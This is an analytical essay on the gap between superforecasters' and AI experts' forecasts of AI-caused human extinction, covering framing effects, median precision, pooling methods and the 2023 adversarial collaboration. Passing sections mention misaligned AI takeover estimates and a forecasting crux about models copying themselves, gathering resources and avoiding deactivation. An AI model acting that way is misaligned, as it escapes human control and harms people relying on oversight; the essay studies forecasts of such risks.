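In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample filled in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance" after seeing ten reference probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI extinction. Some retellings mistakenly give the second figure for extinction from any cause.

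For AI, the new answer was 600,000 times smaller than the old one. With eight billion people at risk, expected deaths fell from 160 million to about 270. In percentage points, the answer fell by two, which is less than the 2.62-point gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. In log-odds, the fall was more than six times the gap between those two groups.

The institute changed the notation and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The examples may well account for most of the difference, since someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a lightning death has to give a probability below 1 in 300,000. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group only common examples, such as rolling a five on a die.

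The direction of the change is consistent with the experiments on how people read risks. If "1 in 1,000" feels more alarming than 0.1%, people who want to express a faint worry in the form "1 in X" will choose a larger X, and so give a lower probability.

The institute did not repeat the test on superforecasters or experts. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but had probably been smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. Another commenter imagined superforecasters' answers falling a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold. The medians would then be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, making superforecasters slightly more worried than experts. If both fell a thousandfold, the ratio would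 stay at 7.9 but the percentage-point gap would almost disappear. Karger said in the Rodriguez and Harris episode that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### How far the evidence applies to rival forecasts

None of these experiments showed readers two groups' estimates of the same unique event. In the drug studies, the two percentages describe patients with and without treatment, and the difference between them is the benefit of choosing treatment. In the XPT, at least one group is wrong about the risk. A more persuasive drug statistic makes people more willing to take the drug, but "eight times as high" gives readers no reason to prefer either forecast. It could lead one reader to take AI more seriously and another to dismiss the experts as alarmist.

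The findings on perceived size should carry over better, because a ratio omits the starting risk whether it compares patients or forecasters. Readers would probably misread logarithmic axes here too, though the pandemic charts showed growth over time and a chart of the XPT medians would not. The emotional explanation for "1 in x" fits less well, because there is no single victim to picture in a 1 in 33 chance that everyone dies.

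There is less reason to expect effects on policy. The Cochrane review found no studies of policy makers and none that measured behaviour. It rated the overall quality of the evidence as moderate.

### A fairer way to report the gap

A short report of the result could read:

*In 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. That is about 30 in 1,000 against 4 in 1,000. The experts' estimate was 2.6 percentage points higher, or nearly eight times as high.*

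Both probabilities come first because readers can work out everything else from them. Some experimental evidence supports giving both. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, a 2009 trial on decisions about statins, cites a review in which people judged a treatment's effect more accurately from the percentages with and without treatment than from the relative reduction, even when they also knew the starting risk.

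The difference and the ratio belong in the same sentence so that readers don't judge the gap by only one of them. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials similarly recommend giving relative measures together with absolute ones, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021).

Frequencies with a shared denominator, such as 30 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000, are easier to compare than "1 in 33" and "1 in 263", where the smaller risk has the larger number. A general report can leave out log-odds, which would need a paragraph of explanation and, for probabilities this low, give almost the same information as the ratio. A chart of two medians adds little, but if one is included, it should show both values beside the points and state the type and range of the axis.

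## How the gap depends on who is counted and how their answers are summarised

Individual estimates differed far more within each group than the two groups' medians did. The AI experts' median is 7.9 times the superforecasters' median. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding six who answered exactly zero.

### The spread within each group

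The institute published the individual answers. Taking the base-ten logarithm of each answer, which turns 1% into −2 and 0.1% into −3, spreads out the superforecasters' answers that are bunched near zero. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1 in 5 million. The annual risks listed in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* imply that, among all participants, the lowest answer above zero was 1 in 100 billion and the highest was about 92%. Both probably came from superforecasters, because the highest answer in that group was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

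Two of the 29 AI experts gave answers far below the rest. The other 27 answers are spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. If they were spaced perfectly evenly, the median of all 29 would be 2.4%, which is close enough to the actual 3% for rough calculations. The middle half of the 29 answers (the interquartile range) would then run from about 0.4% to 17%.

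The lower end of that range is almost the same as the superforecasters' median, so about a quarter of the 29 AI experts thought extinction less likely than the typical superforecaster did. Knowing someone's group would help in guessing their answer, but the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Participants disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear war. All participants' estimates of AI extinction ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, after excluding zeros and the highest and lowest 5% of answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives the annualised ratio between the top and bottom of this range as about 489,000, compared with about 5,800 for nuclear extinction. The 15 specialists in existential risk in general were the group that disagreed least about AI, but even their answers for 2100 differed by one or two orders of magnitude.

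### How precise a median of 29 answers is

A different set of 29 AI experts would have produced a different median. If experts are drawn at random from a large population, each one's answer has an even chance of being above or below the population's true median, so the number of answers below it has the same odds as the number of heads in 29 coin tosses. There is a 94% chance of getting between 10 and 19 heads, and so the same chance that the true median is between the 10th and 20th answers, ranked from lowest to highest.

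With the even spacing assumed above, those two answers are about 0.7% and 9%. The AI experts' median would be less than twice the superforecasters' 0.38% at the bottom of this interval and 23 times as high at the top. The true interval may be narrower, because people like to answer in round numbers such as 1% or 5%, which bunches the answers together. But the calculation also treats the experts as a random sample when they were volunteers, and no formula based on the number of answers can correct for who chose to take part.

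The superforecasters' median is more precise because it comes from 88 people, but it also changes when some of them are left out. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives separate medians for participants who completed a survey after the tournament. Among the 78 superforecasters who did, the median tournament forecast was 0.225% instead of 0.38%. Among the 21 AI experts who did, it was 2% instead of 3%. Counting only these participants narrows the gap by about a third, from 2.6 to 1.8 percentage points, but raises the ratio slightly, from 7.9 to 8.9.

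Some of the answers may be unreliable. Participants recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and one teammate who expected fewer than 100 people ever to be born in the future. Another participant believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster by mistake. A few careless answers can have a large effect on an average but have little effect on a median.

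### Averages and geometric means

Instead of the median, we could use the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, or the geometric mean of odds. The latter averages everyone's log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* calculates all three for the 156 participants who gave an answer above zero, after converting each person's estimate into a constant annual risk over 78 years. Converting back gives these approximate risks for the whole period:

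| Statistic | Annual risk | Risk to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.12% | between 3.5% and 8.9% |

The last entry is a range because the average of the annual risks does not determine the average of the long-run risks. Even at the low end of that range, the arithmetic mean is about eight times the geometric mean. For the same set of answers, the choice of statistic therefore makes at least as much difference as the choice between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median.

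These figures combine all the participants, so they give only a rough idea of how the gap would change if it were measured with averages instead of medians. High answers have a large effect on an arithmetic mean. One answer of 92% raises the average of 88 people by more than a percentage point, and that increase is almost three times the superforecasters' median. The AI experts' average would be about 13% if their answers were spaced as described earlier. For the ratio to stay at 7.9, the superforecasters' average could be no higher than 1.7%, and the single answer of 92% would account for most of that. Using averages would probably reduce the ratio between the groups but increase the difference in percentage points.

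Low answers have a similar influence on the geometric mean of odds, and superforecasters gave many of the lowest answers, so using this statistic would probably increase the ratio between the groups. The size of the increase depends on how zeros are handled, because a single zero makes a group's geometric mean zero.

Six superforecasters and one expert answered zero. They may have thought AI extinction impossible or rounded down a very small number. Leaving them out removes the most sceptical people, but including them in a geometric mean requires making up a number to replace each zero. If we use 1 in a quadrillion instead of 1 in a million, the superforecasters' geometric mean falls by a factor of four. The ratio between the groups then doubles if the expert who answered zero specialises in AI, and quadruples if they specialise in another field. The median is the same with either replacement.

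### People who best predicted others' answers

The gap narrows a great deal among the participants who best predicted what others in the tournament would say, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewarded. Hadshar reports medians for the top fifth of each group:

| Participants | Superforecasters | AI experts | Percentage-point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 2.09 |
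| Top fifth at predicting others | 0.088% | 0.24% | 0.15 | 2.7 | 1.00 |

The gap shrinks by a factor of 17 in percentage points and by about half in log-odds. The best predictors among the AI experts had a lower median forecast than the superforecasters as a whole.

However, there were only five of those experts and 16 of the superforecasters. The median of five answers is the third highest. Even the range from the lowest to the highest of the five would have only a 94% chance of containing the true median of the wider group of experts those five represent.

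Skill at predicting other participants' answers is also doubtful evidence of skill at predicting extinction. Hadshar considers a link plausible but says there isn't enough evidence for one. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People often assume that others think as they do, and anyone with a very high estimate who assumed this would have predicted the others badly. Selecting people by this skill would then exclude many of those with high estimates, whether or not those estimates were accurate.

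That cannot be the full explanation. If the ranking merely favoured people with typical views, the best predictors among the superforecasters should have answered close to 0.38%, but their median was less than a quarter of that. Perhaps people who think carefully about others' reasoning also become more sceptical of high estimates. With 16 people, the low median could equally be due to chance.

### Other groups of experts

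"Expert" can refer to several different populations, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which one we compare with the superforecasters.

| Group | Median | Difference from 0.38% | Ratio to 0.38% | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the XPT, 2022 | 3% | 2.6 points | 8 | 2.1 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 4.6 points | 13 | 2.6 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 24.6 points | 66 | 4.5 |

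Only the first row compares answers to the same question. The researchers in the second row were asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future. There were 2,778 of them, compared with 29 in the XPT, and all had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Self-selection is a problem here too, because people worried about AI may have been more willing to reply, and only about 17% of the researchers invited to the previous year's edition of the survey did.

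The third row comes from 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. In February 2026 they estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their mean was 34%, and half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, so every respondent gave a higher figure than the XPT's median AI expert.

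Part of the 66-fold ratio is due to the wording of the summit question, which covered disempowerment and did not specify AI as the cause. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave 1% for extinction from any cause, and the summit figure of 25% is only 25 times that. Respondents also interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and another would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence as disempowerment.

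People who devote their careers to preventing a disaster will usually think it fairly likely. One critic of the survey objected that the organisers chose guests partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and that the results covered perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. The organisers accepted that the event selected for certain views. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers who are sceptical of extinction risk, some of whom would presumably give estimates below one in a million.

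The Forecasting Research Institute's written report on the 2023 follow-up gives 20% for the worried participants and 0.12% for the sceptics. These figures are slightly closer together than the ones Karger quoted in his interview, but the first is still about 167 times the second. Two of the 11 sceptics were experts in the field, so this larger gap is not strictly between experts and superforecasters.

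Skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record in competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) at 25% by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A takeover might not kill everyone, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to human extinction within the following 300 years. Applying his guess to Samotsvety's estimate gives an extinction risk of about 6%, still 16 times the superforecasters' median. The thirteen Samotsvety forecasters who contributed are also a small group, but their estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that good forecasters in general consider the risk negligible.

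### Combining the two estimates

Someone who can't decide which group to believe may want to combine the two probabilities into one. A linear pool, which is a weighted arithmetic average, gives (0.38% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 1.69% with equal weights. The geometric mean of the odds is √(0.003815 × 0.03093) = 0.01086, which is a probability of 1.07%.

For expected-value calculations, the linear pool is the right choice. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that the superforecasters have the correct probability and a 50% chance that the AI experts do. The two estimates imply about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths, which average 135 million, or 1.69% of eight billion. If the government used the geometric mean instead, it would expect about 86 million deaths and undervalue every measure against the risk by more than a third, given its own beliefs.

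The same reasoning works for any weights. If w is the probability that the AI experts are right, the overall probability of extinction is

w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%.

This is the ordinary rule for combining probabilities over two possibilities that exclude each other. Here are both methods with different weights:

| Weight on the AI experts' 3% | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
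| 1% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| 10% | 0.64% | 0.47% |
| 30% | 1.17% | 0.71% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 90% | 2.74% | 2.45% |

Giving the AI experts a weight of just 10% raises the linear pool to 0.64%, more than two-thirds above the superforecasters' figure. Almost half of that 0.64% comes from the experts' estimate, even though someone using these weights thinks the superforecasters are nine times more likely to be right. Giving the superforecasters a 10% weight instead lowers the experts' 3% by less than a tenth, to 2.74%. A small doubt about a low estimate therefore changes the expected value proportionally more than a small doubt about a high one.

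The geometric mean of odds is still useful for describing where opinion is centred. It gives a probability of 1.07%, which is equally far from both medians because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.8 in either direction would move it to one of them. If new evidence doubles both groups' odds, the geometric mean doubles too. The odds from a linear pool with fixed weights don't quite double, because evidence of danger should also increase the weight on the group that considered danger more likely.

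But the number to multiply by the stakes is usually a person's overall probability of extinction, not the centre of their beliefs. Suppose someone's uncertainty about the log-odds follows a bell curve centred on 1.07%, with 0.38% and 3% each one standard deviation away. Their overall probability of extinction is about 1.8%, because the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones lower it.

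If a decision-maker thought each of the 163 participants equally likely to be right, the linear pool would be the arithmetic mean of all their answers. With the zeros included, that mean is somewhere between 3.3% and 8.6%, above both groups' medians. Using 1.69% instead assumes that each group's median deserves all of that group's weight and the extreme answers deserve none. That is reasonable if the highest answers were careless, but harder to defend if some came from people who had thought carefully about the question and were unusually worried.

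### What the accuracy study implies for the weights

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) is the best available evidence on whom to trust. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which could easily be due to chance.

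The 38 questions were an undemanding test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting that little would change worked well on such questions, and would have done so whether the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% or 3%.

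The AI questions, taken alone, favour the experts. These are the probabilities each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts | Likelihood ratio favouring the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
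| International Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get evidence of about 65 to 1 that the AI experts understood AI progress better. They aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models explains all of them. Counting them as one observation of average strength gives about 2.8 to 1. Someone who began with equal weights, and thought that only understanding AI progress mattered for estimating extinction, would then put 74% of the weight on the AI experts and get a linear pool of 2.3%.

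The experts' better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. They predicted faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the outcome was 0.01 million.

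The study found no useful evidence for extending its findings on AI progress to extinction risk, because short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-range risk. Experts who were worried about AI and experts who were sceptical of the danger had made very similar short-range forecasts, so the results could hardly favour either group. More accurate members of the public tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but the public as a group was far less accurate than the tournament participants, by 1.82 standard deviations.

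The study supports combining opinions, because the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Relying on one admired forecaster, on either side of the debate, therefore seems unwise. But the study doesn't show whether to use 1.69% or 1.07%, because it compared a group median with individuals, on questions where few probabilities were this small.

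Equal weights are a sensible starting point given such similar records. A weight of 10% or 90% needs further argument, perhaps about how much knowledge of AI helps with a question that also involves war, biology and the survival of remote communities.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, and applying it directly to equal weights would raise the linear pool from 1.69% to 2.7%. If he doesn't, the pool would fall only to 1.6%. Either change would be justified only to the extent that being right about the arrival of AGI makes a group more likely to be right about extinction.

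## How the gap changes with the date, the severity of the harm and the arrival of advanced AI

In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. The gap between the two groups' forecasts was smaller in percentage points for 2030 and for 2050, but much larger as a ratio.

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Percentage-point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
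|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 | 5.3 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 | 3.6 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 2.1 |

The gap in percentage points grows almost automatically as the deadline gets later. Both medians start close to zero, so they can't be many points apart at first, and a consistent forecaster's probability can't fall with a later deadline, because extinction by 2030 would also count as extinction by 2100. The fall in the ratio is more informative. It falls because the superforecasters' median rises 3,800-fold between the first date and the last, while the AI experts' median rises 150-fold.

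The ratio of 200 is sensitive to tiny changes in the superforecasters' estimate, though. Their median for 2030 is one in a million, and few people could confidently choose between that and one in 100,000. If the median had been one in 100,000, the ratio would have been 20, and the gap would still have rounded to 0.02 percentage points.

Subtracting each median from the next gives a rough idea of how much risk each group saw in each period.

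| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Share of the 2.62-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 1% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.03% | 1.08% | 36 | 40% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.35% | 1.9% | 5.4 | 59% |

The AI experts' medians imply a risk of about 0.054% a year between 2030 and 2050, falling to 0.038% a year in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' medians imply a risk rising from 0.0015% to 0.007% a year over the same periods. So the groups seem to have disagreed about when the danger would be greatest as well as how great it would be. These rates are only approximate because they come from subtracting medians for different dates, and the person with the middle answer for 2050 may not be the person with the middle answer for 2100.

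We can also express the gap in years. The superforecasters' estimate for the risk by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' estimate passes that level in about 2037 if we interpolate linearly between their medians for 2030 and 2050, or in about 2045 if we interpolate on a logarithmic scale. That is 55 to 63 years earlier than the superforecasters.

### Catastrophe compared with extinction

For AI catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity, both groups gave higher probabilities.

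| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Percentage-point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 | 3.6 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

As with the forecasts for all causes combined, the gap over catastrophe by 2100 is larger than the gap over extinction in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. Here it is almost four times as large in percentage points and slightly smaller in log-odds.

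Percentage points track expected deaths well for a single outcome, but a one-point chance of catastrophe represents fewer expected deaths than a one-point chance of extinction. Subtracting the median extinction forecast from the median catastrophe forecast gives the chance of a catastrophe with survivors, which is 1.75% for superforecasters and 9% for AI experts, a gap of 7.25 points. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of eight billion people, that gap would represent 58 million expected deaths, compared with 210 million for the extinction gap. If it killed half, the gap would represent 290 million. The XPT question sets only a minimum death toll, so we can't say which gap represents more expected deaths.

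The medians show that superforecasters and AI experts disagree about extinction mainly because they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Extinction would almost always involve a catastrophe first, so dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives the approximate chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. For 2100, this is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio between their medians for catastrophe is 5.6, and multiplying the two gives, allowing for rounding, the overall ratio of 7.9 for extinction.

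The argument that AI could hardly reach the last few thousand people explains much less of the gap by 2100 than might be expected, because superforecasters already gave a probability 5.6 times lower than the AI experts' for a catastrophe that 90% of humanity could survive. The argument explains more of the gap at earlier dates. For 2050, the superforecasters' figures imply a 4% chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, while the AI experts' figures imply 22%, and that difference accounts for nearly half of the log-odds gap.

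### Estimates that assume AGI by 2070

Two people could disagree about the risk of extinction from AI because one expects advanced AI much sooner, or because one thinks it more dangerous once it exists. The XPT's main questions didn't separate these two reasons. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that causes a comparably profound transformation. They asked the same questions about transformative AI, which they defined by its economic effect, with world output in one year more than 15% above its previous peak.

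The first row below repeats the respondents' tournament forecasts for comparison.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Percentage-point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 4 | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3 |
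| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 2 | 1.7 |

Suppose that AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI had arrived by 2070. Then

probability of AI extinction = probability that AGI arrives × probability of extinction if it does.

The superforecasters' figures imply a 22.5% chance that AGI arrives in time (0.225 ÷ 1), and the AI experts' imply 33% (2 ÷ 6). The experts' implied chance of arrival is about 1.5 times the superforecasters', and their estimate of the risk after arrival is 6 times as high. Multiplied together, these ratios give the overall ratio of 8.9. On a logarithmic scale, about 18% of the disagreement is over whether AGI will arrive in time and 82% is over what happens afterwards. With the full groups' medians of 0.38% and 3%, the ratio for arrival falls to 1.3.

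How the disagreement splits between arrival and danger depends heavily on the definition of advanced AI. For transformative AI, the same calculation gives a 22.5% chance of arrival from the superforecasters' figures and 67% from the AI experts'. The overall ratio is then roughly 3 × 3, with arrival and danger contributing equally.

Neither version is exact, because the product of two medians is usually not the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might give AGI a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and put the risk of extinction if it does at 10%, 1% and 2% respectively. Their overall estimates are 2%, 0.5% and 1.8%, so the median is 1.8%. But the median chance of arrival is 50% and the median risk after arrival is 2%, which multiply to 1%.

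A more serious problem is that the follow-up questions were about human extinction but did not name AI as the cause. In the tournament itself, the medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts from all fields. Superforecasters and AI experts later gave exactly the same answers when told to assume AGI. Taken literally, this means that the arrival of AGI would not change the risk of extinction, and it is very hard to believe that either group thinks so. Most likely, many respondents read the follow-up as another question about AI, and the figures matched exactly because people tend to answer in round numbers.

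If the answers that assume AGI did include other causes of extinction, we need to subtract them. The tournament medians leave about 0.62% for non-AI extinction among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Subtracting those amounts leaves 0.38% and 3% for AI, a ratio of 7.9. In that case, the timing of AGI would explain none of the gap. The post-tournament survey is therefore consistent with timing explaining anywhere from none to half of the disagreement.

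Extending the deadline to 2200 narrows the gap from 5 percentage points to 4, and the ratio from 6 to 2.3. The extra century adds two points to the superforecasters' estimate and one to the AI experts'. With so few AI experts, a change of one point may mean very little, but the narrowing is consistent with the tournament medians, where superforecasters also placed more of the risk late in the period.

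### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In 2023 the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI worked together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the organisers chose sceptics who had put AI extinction below 1% in the XPT, and concerned participants whom they expected to say more than 10%. This selection made a gap of at least tenfold very likely.

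The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept either the world population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A future in which AI took control but left a prosperous human population would not count.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned | Percentage-point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
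|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of project | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 | 5.8 |
| End of project | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.3 |

Eight weeks of work narrowed the gap by a fifth in percentage points, by a third as a ratio, and by 8% in log-odds. The choice of scale also affects how much each group appears to have moved. In percentage points, almost all the convergence came from the concerned group, whose estimate fell by five points while the sceptics' rose by 0.02. In log-odds, the sceptics' increase accounts for nearly two-fifths of the convergence.

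Not all of this was due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six cited how governments and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A fourth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, which lowered the estimate without implying a safer future. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

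By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two groups' ranges almost overlapped. Their final average forecasts were 0.46% and 23.8%, a ratio of 52, compared with 167 for the medians.

### How far one answer could close the gap

Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The most promising crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the outside world. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

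Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the likely effect with the median pair on this question, a sceptic and a concerned participant given the aliases Blake and Yael.

| Estimate of existential catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

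Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 22%. Weighting the gap under each outcome by its probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, so learning the answer should narrow the original 22.7-point gap by about one point.

Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected narrowing of the gap at 1.22 percentage points, or 5.35%. They measured disagreement with a logarithmic score, and the 1.22 seems to come from applying that 5.35% to the gap in percentage points. Calculating the narrowing directly in percentage points gives 1.04 points, or 4.6% of the gap. In log-odds, the expected narrowing is 1.7%.

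Even this small convergence depends on whose probabilities we use. Yael's own expected estimate after the answer is

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%,

which is where Yael started. A consistent forecaster can't expect a piece of news to move their estimate in a particular direction, because they would already have moved. The expected closure appears only because the pooled 22% chance of finding dangerous abilities is lower than Yael's 31.5%. Likewise, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that if a single question could be expected to remove much of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

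As with the groups' initial estimates, closing one percentage point of the final gap removes about 1% of the log-odds distance if the concerned group moves and over 40% if the sceptics do. The METR crux would mostly move the concerned group. If evaluators did not find the dangerous abilities, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 22.8%. If they did, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%, about ten times its starting value, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance. It is fair to say that the crux closes one point out of twenty on average, but that average doesn't show how much the sceptics would change their view after a finding they thought very unlikely.

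Some answers would probably drive the groups further apart. One crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would say by 2030 that they had halved their own estimates of existential catastrophe. Concerned participants would become much less worried if this happened and more worried if it didn't, which both groups thought more likely. Most sceptics wouldn't change their views either way. For the median pair on that question, the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

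Another question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or higher in 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. A consistent forecaster whose current estimate is 0.38% can give at most a 7.6% chance of later being at 5% or above, since 7.6% of 5% is 0.38%. The sceptics' answer is within that limit. Someone who agrees with the concerned group's 30%, and trusts superforecasters to respond sensibly to evidence, has a reason to think superforecasters should already be at 1.5% (30% of 5%) or more.

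### Less severe harms and a longer horizon

The collaboration also helps to separate disagreement about extinction from disagreement about AI harm in general, because the same 22 people answered questions about both. The median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants. These medians differ by a factor of 32, which is smaller than the factor for existential catastrophe, but by 31 percentage points, which is a larger difference. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe, which is true only of the ratio.

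The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned participants about some outcomes short of mass death. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a severe fall in human well-being by 2100, while the concerned participants gave 2%. The two groups disagreed most about AI systems causing extinction without human misuse. The sceptics' median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction was 0.02%, and the concerned participants' was 12%, which is 600 times as high. For unintentional extinction, the medians were 0.01% and 3%.

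The organisers then combined several bad outcomes into one question with a 1,000-year horizon. It covered extinction caused by AI, the loss of at least half the human population, and a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
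| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

People often cite the last row as a sign of hidden agreement. Both groups thought AI was quite likely to cause severe harm eventually, and their medians were only 10 percentage points apart, a ratio of 1.3. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, but their median for the whole millennium is 30%, because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.

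The agreement came from both broadening the question to include milder harms and extending its deadline. With the deadline still at 2100, counting all the bad outcomes cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6 but widens the gap from 19.9 to 27.4 percentage points. Extending the deadline to 3023 then cuts the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points. Including milder harms therefore accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, but only the later deadline narrows the gap in percentage points.

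The similar totals are weak evidence of a shared view of the distant future. Someone with little idea of what AI will do by 3023 might say 30% or 40% simply to avoid calling the outcome likely or unlikely. The first row matters much more for decisions about the next few decades, and the groups are 27 points apart there.

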